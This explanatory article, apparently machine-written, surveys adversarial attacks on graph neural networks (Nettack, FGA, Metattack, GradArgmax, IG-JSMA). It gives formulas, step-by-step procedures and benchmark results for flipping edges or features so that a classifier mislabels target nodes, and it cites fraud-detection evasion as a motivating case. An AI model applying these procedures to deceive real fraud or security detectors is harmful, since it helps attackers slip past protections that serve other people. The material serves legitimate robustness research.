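# Gradient-based attacks on graph neural networks, and why they can fail on clusters of connected nodes

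## What is a graph neural network, and what counts as an attack on one of its nodes?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, a set of items (nodes) connected by links (edges). It computes an output for each node from that node's data and the data of nearby nodes. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes GNNs as the default choice wherever data have relational structure, and lists fraud detection and cybersecurity among twelve fields of use. GNNs gain accuracy from the edges, but this reliance also makes them vulnerable. An attacker who wants a particular account or web page misclassified can alter a few edges or data entries in the input graph without changing the model. Substantial research on such attacks began in 2018. Much of it considers one target node at a time, which leaves open what happens when the targets are neighbours.

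The usual example is a citation network, in which each node is a paper and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Each paper also has a list of features, which in the standard datasets record the words that occur in it. Node classification here means assigning every paper to its field when only a small share of the papers have labels. Fraud detection can be set up the same way, with customers as nodes and their connections as edges. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a credit-scoring system in which fraudsters fake connections to several high-credit customers to get past the detector.

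Two tables hold all of this information. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, and its entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node and one column per feature.

### The graph convolutional network

Most of the attack literature takes as its victim the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. Its two-layer form is

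$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A}\,X\,W^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right).$$

$W^{(0)}$ is a matrix of learned weights that turns each node's features into a short list of hidden numbers (sixteen in Kipf and Welling's experiments on citation networks). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second learned matrix, $W^{(1)}$, turns the hidden numbers into one score per class, and softmax converts each node's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Row $v$ of $Z$ holds the probabilities for node $v$, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability.

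The graph enters the network through $\hat{A}$, the normalised adjacency matrix. Adding an edge from every node to itself gives $\tilde{A} = A + I$, which is then scaled to give $\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$, where $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of row sums of $\tilde{A}$. If node $i$ has $d_i$ neighbours, its diagonal entry in $\hat{A}$ is $1/(d_i+1)$, its entry for a neighbour $j$ is $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$, and every other entry in its row is zero. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ therefore replaces a node's numbers with roughly a weighted average of its own numbers and its neighbours', in which neighbours with more links get smaller weights and the weights need not add up to 1.

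Without $\hat{A}$, a GCN is an ordinary neural network that classifies each paper from its words alone. Kipf and Welling compared the two using 20 labelled papers per class. On a citation network called Cora, the version without the graph classified 55.1% of test papers correctly, and the GCN 81.5%. On a second network, Citeseer, the figures were 46.5% and 70.3%. The scores are a decade old, but the gap between them measures how much of the model's accuracy comes from edges that an attacker might change.

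### Why a prediction depends on two steps of the graph

Each multiplication by $\hat{A}$ carries information along one edge. After the first, a node's hidden numbers mix its own features with those of its immediate neighbours. The second mixes in the neighbours' hidden numbers, which already contain features from one step further out. The formula has only two multiplications, so the features of a paper three citations away have no effect on the prediction. A GCN with $K$ layers uses features from up to $K$ steps away, and Kipf and Welling got their best results on the citation graphs with two or three layers.

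Edge changes can affect a prediction from slightly further away than feature changes, because the weight on a node two steps away depends on how many links that node has. Linking that node to a distant paper raises its degree and so slightly shrinks its contribution, even though the distant paper's words never reach the target. The two-step limit also holds only while the weights $W$ stay fixed. If someone retrains the model on the altered graph, a change near any labelled node can shift the weights and therefore every prediction.

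### The linearised model

The ReLU in the middle makes exact analysis awkward, and it turns out to contribute little on these datasets. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, removed it. The two weight matrices then collapse into a single matrix $W$, and the model becomes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}^2 X W\right).$$

This linear model scored 81.0% on Cora and 71.9% on Citeseer, compared with 81.4% and 70.9% for the full GCN in the same experiments. These results support Wu and colleagues' guess that most of the benefit of a GCN comes from local averaging, at least for graphs of this kind.

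For an attacker the linear form is convenient. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, the paper that introduced the attack called Nettack, used it as a stand-in for the real GCN. They also dropped the softmax, since it rescales all of a node's scores together and leaves the differences between their logarithms untouched. What remains is the score matrix $\hat{A}^2XW$, whose entry for node $v$ and class $c$ is

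$$s_{vc} = \sum_u [\hat{A}^2]_{vu}\,[XW]_{uc}.$$

The factor $[XW]_{uc}$ is the evidence that node $u$'s own features give for class $c$. The factor $[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}$ is the weight of that evidence in node $v$'s score for class $c$, and it is zero unless $u$ lies within two steps of $v$. With $W$ fixed, changing an edge alters only the weights, and changing a feature alters only the evidence.

### Homophily

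Averaging over neighbours helps when neighbours are informative, and in a citation network they usually are, because papers mostly cite papers in their own field. The name for this tendency of connected nodes to share a class is homophily. The common measure is the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class:

$$h = \frac{\text{number of edges joining same-class nodes}}{\text{number of edges}}.$$

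*Trustworthy Neighborhoods Mining* (2025) reports that the fraction of edges joining nodes of the same class is 0.81 in Cora and 0.74 in Citeseer. If Cora's edges were placed without regard to class and its seven classes were of equal size, the fraction would be about 0.14.

Kipf and Welling wanted to avoid assuming that linked nodes are similar. They objected to earlier methods, which penalised different outputs for linked nodes during training, because edges need not encode similarity. Their model has no such penalty, but its averaging step brings much of the assumption back, since two linked nodes average over overlapping sets of neighbours and so tend to get similar numbers and similar predictions. Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, state the current view that standard GNN propagation implicitly assumes homophily and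 degrades without it. They caution that one homophily ratio for a whole graph can hide the fact that some neighbourhoods are nearly uniform while others are very mixed.

The reliance on homophily also affects which changes to the edges do damage. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, proved that on homophilous graphs an effective attack on the edges always lowers homophily, either by adding links between nodes of different classes or by removing links between nodes of the same class. However, many changes that lower homophily don't help the attacker.

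### The margin

Researchers measure how close a node is to misclassification by its margin, the score of the node's true class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means the model misclassifies the node. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, compute the margin from the model's output scores, while Zügner and colleagues use differences of log-probabilities. The two versions have the same sign, but their sizes are not directly comparable.

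A small invented example shows how an edge moves the margin in the linear model. Paper $v$ has links to papers $a$ and $b$, and $a$ has a further link to $c$. There are two classes, and the words of each of the four papers favour the true class by one point. Row $v$ of $\hat{A}^2$ gives weights of 0.39 on $v$ itself, 0.22 on $a$, 0.34 on $b$ and 0.14 on $c$, for a margin of 1.09. An attacker then adds an edge from $v$ to a paper $x$ in the other class, which has one link of its own, to $y$. If the words of $x$ and $y$ each favour the wrong class by one point, the margin falls to 0.62. The extra link raises the degree of $v$, which shrinks the combined weight on the original four papers to 0.91, and $x$ and $y$ subtract 0.29. If their words had favoured the wrong class by four points each, the same edge would have taken the margin to −0.24 and the model would have misclassified $v$.

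### What the attacker can do

The attacker looks for a changed graph on which the model gets its targets wrong. In the general form that Jin and colleagues give, with the notation lightly simplified, the problem is to choose a changed graph $G'$ that minimises

$$\sum_{t \in T} \ell\left(f_\theta(G')_t,\; y_t\right),$$

where $T$ is the set of target nodes, $y_t$ is the class of target $t$, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the prediction for $t$ gets worse. The standard vocabulary of the field consists of different ways of filling in this expression.

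In an evasion attack, the weights $\theta$ are trained on the original graph, and the attacker changes the graph afterwards. In a poisoning attack, the model is trained on the changed graph $G'$, so each candidate change alters the weights as well as the input, which makes the attack much harder to optimise. Zügner and colleagues argued that poisoning is the more realistic case for node classification, because the model is usually trained on the same graph that contains the nodes it must classify. Evasion fits a detector that was trained earlier and is still in use without retraining.

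Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's weights. Jin and colleagues concede that this is rarely possible in practice, but white-box attacks measure the worst case. A grey-box attacker has the graph and the training labels but not the weights, and so must train a surrogate model, attack that, and rely on the same changes working against the real one. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the training labels. Jin and colleagues allow such an attacker to see the graph and query the model for its outputs.

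The set $T$ can hold a single node, a chosen group, or every test node. Surveys call the last case untargeted, which is a little misleading, since the attacker wants poor accuracy everywhere. With several targets, the attacker can minimise the whole sum at once or attack the targets one by one. The choice matters when targets lie within two steps of each other, because an edge changed for one target can then alter the scores of another.

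Attacks also differ in which nodes the attacker controls. A direct attack changes the target's own features or edges. An influence attack manipulates other nodes instead, as when a fraudster hijacks some accounts to change how an account outside his control is classified. Zügner and colleagues require every edge the attacker changes to have at least one end at a node the attacker controls, so a direct attack can link the target to any node in the graph.

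Finally, the attacker has a budget $\Delta$, the largest number of flips allowed. A flip is one edge added or removed, or one binary feature switched:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta.$$

The condition $u<v$ makes each undirected edge count once. Some attacks add fake nodes instead, which is a separate line of work. Budgets are often small, between one and five flips per target in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, but there are many possible flips. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, each a possible edge flip, and a direct attack on a single paper has 2,707 possible flips.

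### The test graphs

Nearly every attack in this literature has published results on at least one of two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer. In the versions Kipf and Welling used, Cora's papers fall into seven classes and have 1,433 word features, and Citeseer's fall into six classes and have 3,703. Datasets with the same name can differ between studies, because studies clean the raw data differently and some keep only the largest connected piece of the graph.

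| Version used by | Cora: nodes / edges | Citeseer: nodes / edges |
|---|---|---|
| Kipf and Welling | 2,708 / 5,429 | 3,327 / 4,732 |
| *Trustworthy Neighborhoods Mining* | 2,708 / 5,278 | 3,327 / 4,552 |
| Ngo and colleagues | 2,708 / 5,069 | 3,327 / 3,668 |
| Zügner and colleagues (largest connected piece) | 2,810 / 7,981 (a variant, Cora-ML) | 2,110 / 3,757 |

So an attack success rate on "Citeseer" in one paper may come from a graph with a third fewer nodes than the "Citeseer" graph in another. All versions of these graphs are small and sparse. By Kipf and Welling's counts, the average Cora paper has four links and the average Citeseer paper fewer than three, so one false edge makes up a large share of a typical node's neighbourhood. Ngo and colleagues found that nodes with many links are much harder to attack, even in undefended models. They warn that results from graphs like these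 may overstate how fragile GNNs are on real networks, where nodes tend to have far more neighbours.

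## How did attacks on graphs begin, and why does an ordinary gradient pick the wrong edges?

The first attacks on graphs adapted a method from image recognition. By 2018, researchers were using gradients to find tiny pixel changes that made a neural network misclassify an image. A gradient gives the slope of an output, such as the model's loss, with respect to every input number. Training software computes all these slopes in one backward pass, which gives a score to every possible change. Four attacks on graphs followed in 2018 and early 2019, and their designers disagreed about how far to trust a gradient when the data consist of zeros and ones.

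### Two attacks borrowed from images

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, moves every pixel of an image $x$ by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss $J$ for the true class $y$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J_\theta(x, y)\right).$$

The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, changes a few inputs instead of all of them, and looks at the model's outputs, not its loss. If $F_c$ is the output for the class $c$ that the attacker wants, input $i$ gets the score

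$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_c}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j \ne c} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0, \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_c}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\displaystyle\sum_{j \ne c} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An input scores well if increasing it raises the output for the wanted class and lowers the outputs for the others. When the outputs are probabilities that add up to 1, the others must together fall by as much as the wanted class rises. The score is therefore the square of the slope of the wanted class's probability with respect to that input, wherever that slope is positive.

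Neither method carries over to a graph unchanged. FGSM's sign rule would alter all 3.7 million possible edges of Cora by a small fraction, but a citation either exists or doesn't. The graph versions therefore drop the sign rule, rank the entries by the size of their gradients, and flip the top few. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted both methods in this way. This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who linearised the GCN.

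### Nettack: computing the effect of every flip

Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack to attack one target node at a time by editing edges, features or both, mainly in the poisoning setting. They considered gradients unsuited to discrete data, so Nettack computes the true effect of each flip instead. It trains the linear surrogate $\hat{A}^2XW$ on the original graph, recalculates the target's scores for every permitted flip, and keeps the flip that lowers the margin most. It then repeats the search on the changed graph until the budget runs out. Because the search is greedy, it can miss two flips that work only as a pair.

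Trying every flip can be fast because the target's scores depend on a single row of $\hat{A}^2$. Each entry in that row is a sum of a few terms involving the degrees of two nodes and the neighbours they share. One flip changes only some of these terms, and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates an entry in constant time.

Nettack also has to keep the altered graph plausible. In many real networks the number of nodes with $d$ links falls off roughly as a power of $d$. Before accepting an edge flip, Nettack fits a power law to the degrees in the original graph and another to those in the changed graph, then tests statistically whether a single law fits both. The threshold is deliberately strict, so two lists of degrees drawn from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time. Nettack adds a word to a paper's features only if the word already occurs often enough alongside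 the paper's other words. Without this rule, the attack added words such as "david" to papers on neural networks.

The experiments used five random splits of each graph and, in each split, 40 target nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly. They allowed up to the target's degree plus two flips per target and retrained the GCN from scratch on every altered graph. The third test graph was PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 US political blogs with 16,714 links and two classes. The table gives the share of targets that the retrained GCN still classified correctly.

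| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Links to random nodes of other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Nettack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Zügner and colleagues attributed FGSM's weaker results to the gradient. They plotted the gradient for individual entries of $A$ against the change in loss that flipping each entry actually caused. The two often matched poorly, and in some plots even their signs differed. On PolBlogs, FGSM did less damage than adding random links to the opposite camp, but on the two citation networks it came within a few points of Nettack.

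### Reinforcement learning, with a gradient method for comparison

At about the same time, *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) treated the attack as a reinforcement learning problem. Its main method, RL-S2V, trains an agent that edits edges one by one and receives a reward of 1 if the model ends up wrong and −1 if it ends up right. The agent needs only the model's predicted labels, and it can attack graphs it has not seen before. Considering every pair of nodes would take too much computation, so the agent chooses one end of an edge and then the other. This cuts the options for each edit from the square of the number of nodes to twice that number.

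GradArgmax is a gradient method for an attacker with full access to the model. It assigns every pair of nodes a coefficient, equal to 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not, and differentiates the loss with respect to each coefficient. It then works through the pairs whose gradients are largest in magnitude, adding an edge where the gradient is positive and deleting one where it is negative.

GradArgmax did badly when the model had to count the connected pieces of a small random graph. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, random edits cut the accuracy of the simplest version of the model from 92.6% to 73.6%, while GradArgmax cut it to 73.9% and RL-S2V to 61.0%. Dai and colleagues suspected the step in which that model adds all its nodes together, because it spreads the gradient over the whole graph and leaves most pairs of nodes with similar values. GradArgmax did well at node classification, where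 the attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the target. It cut accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 71.3%, close to the 70.7% reached by trying every possible deletion, although a sparse graph offers only a handful of edges to delete.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* that GradArgmax cannot add edges to a sparsely stored graph, because it has gradients only for edges that already exist. Storing an entry for every pair of nodes removes this limit, but the number of entries grows with the square of the number of nodes. The Reddit graph in their tests, with 232,965 nodes, would need about 54 billion. Their own attack keeps only the target's two-step neighbourhood and a few promising outside nodes. On a citation network of 19,717 papers, it ran up to 1,976 times faster than Nettack in direct attacks.

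### The fast gradient attack, step by step

The fast gradient attack (FGA) became the standard form of the idea. Chen, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (2018), partly to protect privacy by hiding chosen people from classifiers run on social networks. They did not share Zügner and colleagues' doubts about gradients, and used the size of an edge's gradient to measure its influence on the target.

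Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, give a current statement of the score. Flipping the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} \cdot \Delta A_{ij},$$

where $\Delta A_{ij}$ is $+1$ for adding an edge and $-1$ for removing one. With the target's own loss $L_t = -\ln p_t$ as $L$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the target's true class, the attacker wants the largest increase. The attack then runs as follows.

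1. Train a GCN on the original graph and hold its weights fixed.
2. Compute the slope of $L_t$ with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix. Since an undirected edge occupies two entries, average the two slopes.
3. Multiply each slope by the change available for that pair.
4. Flip the edge with the highest score, and return to step 2 with the new graph until the budget is gone.

Suppose three pairs of nodes have slopes of 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2, and the second and third pairs are each joined by an edge but the first is not. Adding an edge to the first pair scores 0.8, and deleting the second pair's edge scores 0.5. The third pair has the steepest slope, but it is positive, so the loss would rise only if the adjacency entry went above 1. The only possible flip is to delete the edge, which scores −1.2, so FGA skips it.

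On Cora, with 20 random targets per class and up to 20 changed links per target, Chen and colleagues' attack, FGA, made a retrained GCN misclassify every target by changing only the target's own links. It changed an average of 3.2 links per target, while Nettack needed 6.1 and succeeded on 92.9% of targets. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using gradients instead of exact scores, although the results seem to contradict Zügner and colleagues. FGA recomputes its gradient after every flip and works on the GCN itself, whereas Nettack works on a linear stand-in and rejects flips that fail its degree test.

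### Metattack: differentiating through training

The gradient-based attacks described so far compute the gradient with the model's weights held fixed, even when the experimenters retrain the model afterwards. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) removed that simplification in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. Their poisoning attack, usually called Metattack, tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph rather than on a particular target. Because it is a poisoning attack, the relevant loss is the one after the model has trained on the changed edges.

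Each training step, $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_k; A)$, depends on the adjacency matrix $A$. Metattack runs 100 of these steps and applies the chain rule backwards through all of them, treating the graph as a hyperparameter. The resulting meta-gradient measures how the final loss changes with each entry of $A$, including through that entry's effect on the weights. The attacker doesn't know the true labels of most nodes, so the strongest version uses the surrogate's predictions as labels.

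Zügner and Günnemann wrote that gradient updates are neither possible nor "well-suited" for discrete data, since repeated small steps would fill the matrix with fractions. They nevertheless compute the gradient as though fractions were allowed, and then use it only to rank whole flips:

$$S(u,v) = \nabla^{\text{meta}}_{a_{uv}} \cdot (1 - 2a_{uv}).$$

The last factor is 1 for an absent edge and −1 for a present edge, so it serves the same purpose as $\Delta A_{ij}$ in FGA.

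Changing 5% of the edges in Cora-ML raised the share of unlabelled papers that a GCN misclassified from 16.6% to 24.5%. A version of the attack that took less computation and ignored the effect on the weights raised it to only 17.2%, and did no damage on Citeseer. In a test that changed a quarter of a graph's edges, most of the damage came through the weights. A GCN trained on the clean graph still classified 83% of papers correctly when run on the corrupted one, against 85% on the clean one. A GCN trained on the corrupted graph classified only 52% correctly, even when run on the clean graph.

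About 71% of Metattack's changes were new links between papers of different classes. Random changes of the same general kind, which used the true labels to delete links within classes and add links between them, raised misclassification only to 18.0%. So it matters a lot which edges an attack changes, and a gradient can point to the wrong ones even when it includes the effect on training.

### Why the slope misjudges a flip

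Wu, Wang and colleagues give two reasons why a plain gradient misleads on 0/1 data. First, the steepest slope may belong to an entry that cannot move any further, such as a 1 that would have to rise. The sign rules in FGA and Metattack already deal with this. Second, and harder to fix, a gradient describes an infinitesimal step, while a flip moves an entry across its whole range. For a change of size $\delta$, the error in the gradient's estimate grows roughly as $\delta^2$. An image attack that shifts a pixel by 1% of its range therefore makes an error about ten thousand times smaller than a full jump would on an equally curved function.

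Take the function $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, which is 0 up to $x = 0.5$ and then rises in a straight line, reaching 1 at $x = 1$. Flipping $x$ between 0 and 1 therefore changes the output by 1. But the slope at $x = 0$ is 0, so an attacker who relied on it would conclude that the input has no effect. The slope at $x = 1$ is 2, twice the true change. The average slope between 0 and 1 equals the true change, and the integrated-gradients attack is based on this. The projected-gradient attack instead lets adjacency-matrix entries take fractional values while it searches.

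The same thing happens with edges, even in the linear model, which has no ReLU. In the previous section's invented example, adding an edge from paper $v$ to paper $x$ cut the margin of $v$ from 1.09 to 0.62, a fall of 0.47. If the entry for that edge can take any value between 0 and 1, the slope of the margin at 0 is −0.91, so the gradient predicts almost double the real fall. At 1 the slope is only −0.21, so an attacker who started with the edge in place would predict less than half the real effect of deleting it.

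An error of this size matters because it differs between edges, which can change their ranking. Suppose a second candidate, paper $z$, has no links and its words also favour the wrong class by one point.

| Edge added | Change the gradient predicts | Actual change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ to $x$ | −0.91 | −0.47 |
| $v$ to $z$ | −1.14 | −0.41 |

The gradient ranks $z$ first, but linking to $x$ does more damage, because of the degree normalisation in $\hat{A}$. Adding an edge raises the degrees of both its ends, which shrinks the edge's own weight, but the gradient is computed before the edge is added and so uses the old degrees. For $z$, the degree plus one doubles from 1 to 2. For $x$, which already has one link, it rises from 2 to 3, so the gradient exaggerates less. In this model, a plain gradient therefore overrates new links to poorly connected nodes. Nettack scores both edges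 exactly and would choose $x$.

Features are a different matter. In the linear model each feature enters the score in a straight line, so a gradient gives the exact effect of switching a word on or off, as long as the strongest rival class stays the same. For a rival class $c$ and true class $y$, the slope for feature $i$ of node $u$ is

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}\,(W_{ic} - W_{iy}),$$

and Nettack itself uses this gradient to choose its feature changes. Discreteness alone is therefore not the trouble. A gradient goes wrong when the score curves between 0 and 1, which edges cause through the degrees and the full GCN causes through its ReLU as well.

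The gradient can also vanish when the model is very confident in the true class, because the gradient of $-\ln p_t$ contains the factor $1 - p_t$, which shrinks towards zero as $p_t$ approaches 1. For a single target, every edge shares this factor, so the ranking would not change in exact arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, however, $p_t$ can round to 1, and then every edge's score is zero. Li and colleagues had this problem with their surrogate model and dealt with it by dividing the class scores by a constant larger than 1 before the softmax, which pulls the probabilities away from 0 and 1.

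With many targets, the factor differs from node to node, so it does distort the ranking. Peng and Xu (2026) show in *Surrogate as Teacher* that the usual loss gives the largest gradient to nodes the model already misclassifies with confidence, so the attack wastes flips on them. Their loss instead concentrates the gradient on nodes the model is unsure about.

### How much it costs the attacker, and what survives

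Plain gradients can still produce strong attacks on graphs. FGSM left only 3% of Nettack's Cora-ML targets correctly classified, and GradArgmax came within a point of exhaustive search. Even Wu, Wang and colleagues, who had good reason to stress the flaw, found that plain JSMA left just 4 in 100 random targets correctly classified on Cora-ML. Poor choices matter less on small citation networks, because a typical paper has few links and a budget of its degree plus two leaves room for several mistakes. The much denser PolBlogs network, where FGSM left 41% of targets correctly classified and Nettack left 6%, is probably a better guide to how much picking the wrong edges weakens an attack.

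Two of the four attacks are clearly still in use in 2026. Dang and colleagues call FGA widely used and built a new attack on it that distorts a model's confidence without changing its predicted class. They ran into the jump problem too, because a single flip often overshot and changed the class. To address this, they re-ranked the candidate edges to favour ones that keep the class, and searched several sequences of flips in parallel. Peng and Xu call Metattack's meta-gradient approach the dominant one for poisoning a whole graph without access to the trained weights. Their own method still flips one edge at a time, choosing the one with the largest estimated rise in loss. They list EpoAtk, a 2020 attack, among the approach's other descendants. It explores alternatives specifically to get around misleading gradients.

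## How does the integrated-gradients attack choose what to change?

Wu and colleagues, who adapted FGSM and JSMA to graphs, based their 2019 attack on the fact that the average slope between 0 and 1 equals the true effect of a flip. They took the averaging from integrated gradients, a method for explaining a neural network's predictions. That method doesn't fit attacks exactly, because it averages along a path on which all the inputs change together, while an attacker changes only a few.

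### Integrated gradients as an explanation method

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) wanted to divide a network's output among its inputs, for instance to find which pixels led an image classifier to its label. The gradient at the input can miss an input's contribution, because it is 0 where the output has levelled off, even if increasing that input raised the output before that point.

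Their remedy is to compare the input $x$ with a reference input $x'$, such as an all-black image, and to accumulate the gradient along the straight line between them. The score for input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ every input has its reference value, and at $\alpha = 1$ every input has its real value. By the chain rule, the terms for all the inputs together make up the rate at which $F$ changes along the line. Integrating that rate gives the whole change:

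$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Integrated-gradients scores add up to the full change in the model's output, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. With a single input, the one score therefore equals the full change, which is what an attacker with one possible flip needs.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points. For the earlier function $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$, with a reference of 0 and an input of 1, four steps give points at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The slopes are 0, 0, 2 and 2 (software conventionally uses 0 at the corner of a ReLU, here $x = 0.5$), and their average is 1, the true change. Five steps give 1.2, because three of the five points fall on the rising part. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100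 to 1,000. They advise checking that the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, and adding steps if they don't.

The straight line is also a choice, because any path that moves each input steadily from its reference to its real value satisfies completeness, and different paths can divide the total differently among the inputs. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play identical roles.

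### The graph version

An attacker can both remove and add edges, so Wu and colleagues use two references. For removals the reference is the all-zero adjacency matrix, a graph with no links, in which a GCN classifies each paper from its own words. For additions it is the all-one matrix, in which every paper links to every other. Every entry of $\hat{A}$ is then the same, so all the papers get identical scores. Writing $J$ for the matrix with a 1 for every pair of nodes, the two scores for the pair $i$ and $j$ are

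$$S^{-}_{ij} = A_{ij}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\left(\tfrac{k}{m}A\right)}{\partial A_{ij}}, \qquad S^{+}_{ij} = (1-A_{ij})\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\left(J+\tfrac{k}{m}(A-J)\right)}{\partial A_{ij}}.$$

The factors in front limit the scores to possible flips, with $S^{-}$ covering existing edges and $S^{+}$ covering absent ones. Binary features are scored the same way, using an all-zero and an all-one feature matrix.

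The second formula follows the path that Wu and colleagues describe in words, which starts from all ones and gradually removes edges until it reaches the real graph. The real links stay at full strength throughout. Their printed formula instead evaluates the gradient at $\tfrac{k}{m}(1 - A_{ij})$, which is $k/m$ for an absent edge but 0 for an existing one. Taken literally, every real link is missing at every step, and the path ends at a graph containing all the false links. A researcher reproducing the attack should use the path described in words.

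The function $F$ has two versions. In IG-FGSM, $F$ is the model's loss on the target, which the attacker wants to raise. In IG-JSMA, $F$ is the model's output for one class. When the attacker wants any wrong answer, that class is the one the model currently predicts, and the attacker tries to lower its output. The sign of a useful score therefore depends on the version. The conference version of the paper, *Adversarial Examples for Graph Data* (2019), gives the rule for removals more clearly than the preprint, and the rule for additions follows from the formulas.

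| Version | Edges to remove | Edges to add |
|---|---|---|
| IG-FGSM (raise the loss) | most negative $S^{-}$ | most positive $S^{+}$ |
| IG-JSMA (lower the predicted class) | most positive $S^{-}$ | most negative $S^{+}$ |

### One target, step by step

For a single target paper, the untargeted IG-JSMA attack runs as follows.

1. Train a GCN on the original graph and hold its weights fixed.
2. Compute the gradient of the target's winning-class output at each of the $m$ points on the removal path and the $m$ points on the addition path. Do the same for the features.
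3. Rank the possible edge flips in one list and the possible feature flips in another, by how much each should lower the output.
4. Compare the best remaining edge with the best remaining feature, flip the stronger of the two, and move down that list.
5. Repeat step 4 until the budget is gone, skipping any flip that would break a constraint on the graph, such as its spread of degrees.

With 20 steps, the four paths take 80 backward passes on any graph, though each pass costs more on a larger one.

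The published pseudocode has the comparison in step 4 the other way round. It flips the feature if the edge's importance is higher, and otherwise flips the edge. The conference version has the same lines. This is almost certainly a mistake in the write-up. An attack that followed the pseudocode would flip features whenever edges had higher importance, yet Wu and colleagues report that changing features alone generally fails to change the predicted class, and their attack caused nearly every target to be misclassified.

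The attack computes its scores on the original graph and never updates them, whereas FGA recomputes its gradient after every flip. Ranking everything once makes the attack fast, which Wu and colleagues present as an advantage over greedy methods. But the first added edge raises the target's degree, which changes the effect of every later flip, and the ranking doesn't account for this.

For targets with a low margin, Wu and colleagues increase the number of steps, $m$, until the attack's performance stabilizes. Doubling $m$ adds new points between the old ones, so the attack can reuse the earlier gradients and compute only half of the new total.

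### How well it worked

Wu and colleagues tested IG-JSMA on PolBlogs, Citeseer and a graph they call Cora-ML, although its 2,708 papers and 5,429 links match the ordinary Cora that Kipf and Welling used. In the first test, they attacked 40 nodes per graph: the ten that the model classified with the highest scores, the ten with the lowest, and twenty chosen at random. They retrained the GCN after each attack and measured the margin, which here is a difference of probabilities and ranges from −1 to 1. Before the attacks, the margin averaged 0.69 on Cora-ML and 0.64 on Citeseer.

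| Attack | Cora-ML: mean margin | Cora-ML: still correct | Citeseer: mean margin | Citeseer: still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −0.83 | 1 of 40 | −0.78 | 1 of 40 |
| JSMA | −0.83 | 0 of 40 | −0.81 | 2 of 40 |
| Nettack | −0.84 | 1 of 40 | −0.79 | 1 of 40 |
| IG-JSMA | −0.90 | 0 of 40 | −0.88 | 1 of 40 |

IG-JSMA had the lowest average margin on both graphs, and on Cora-ML its results also varied least from node to node. But the attacks caused almost the same number of misclassifications, so most of IG-JSMA's lead comes from making wrong predictions more confident.

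The second test isolated the effect of the averaging by comparing plain JSMA with IG-JSMA on 100 random nodes per graph. The table gives the share of nodes still correctly classified after the attack.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| IG-JSMA | 0% | 1% | 1% |

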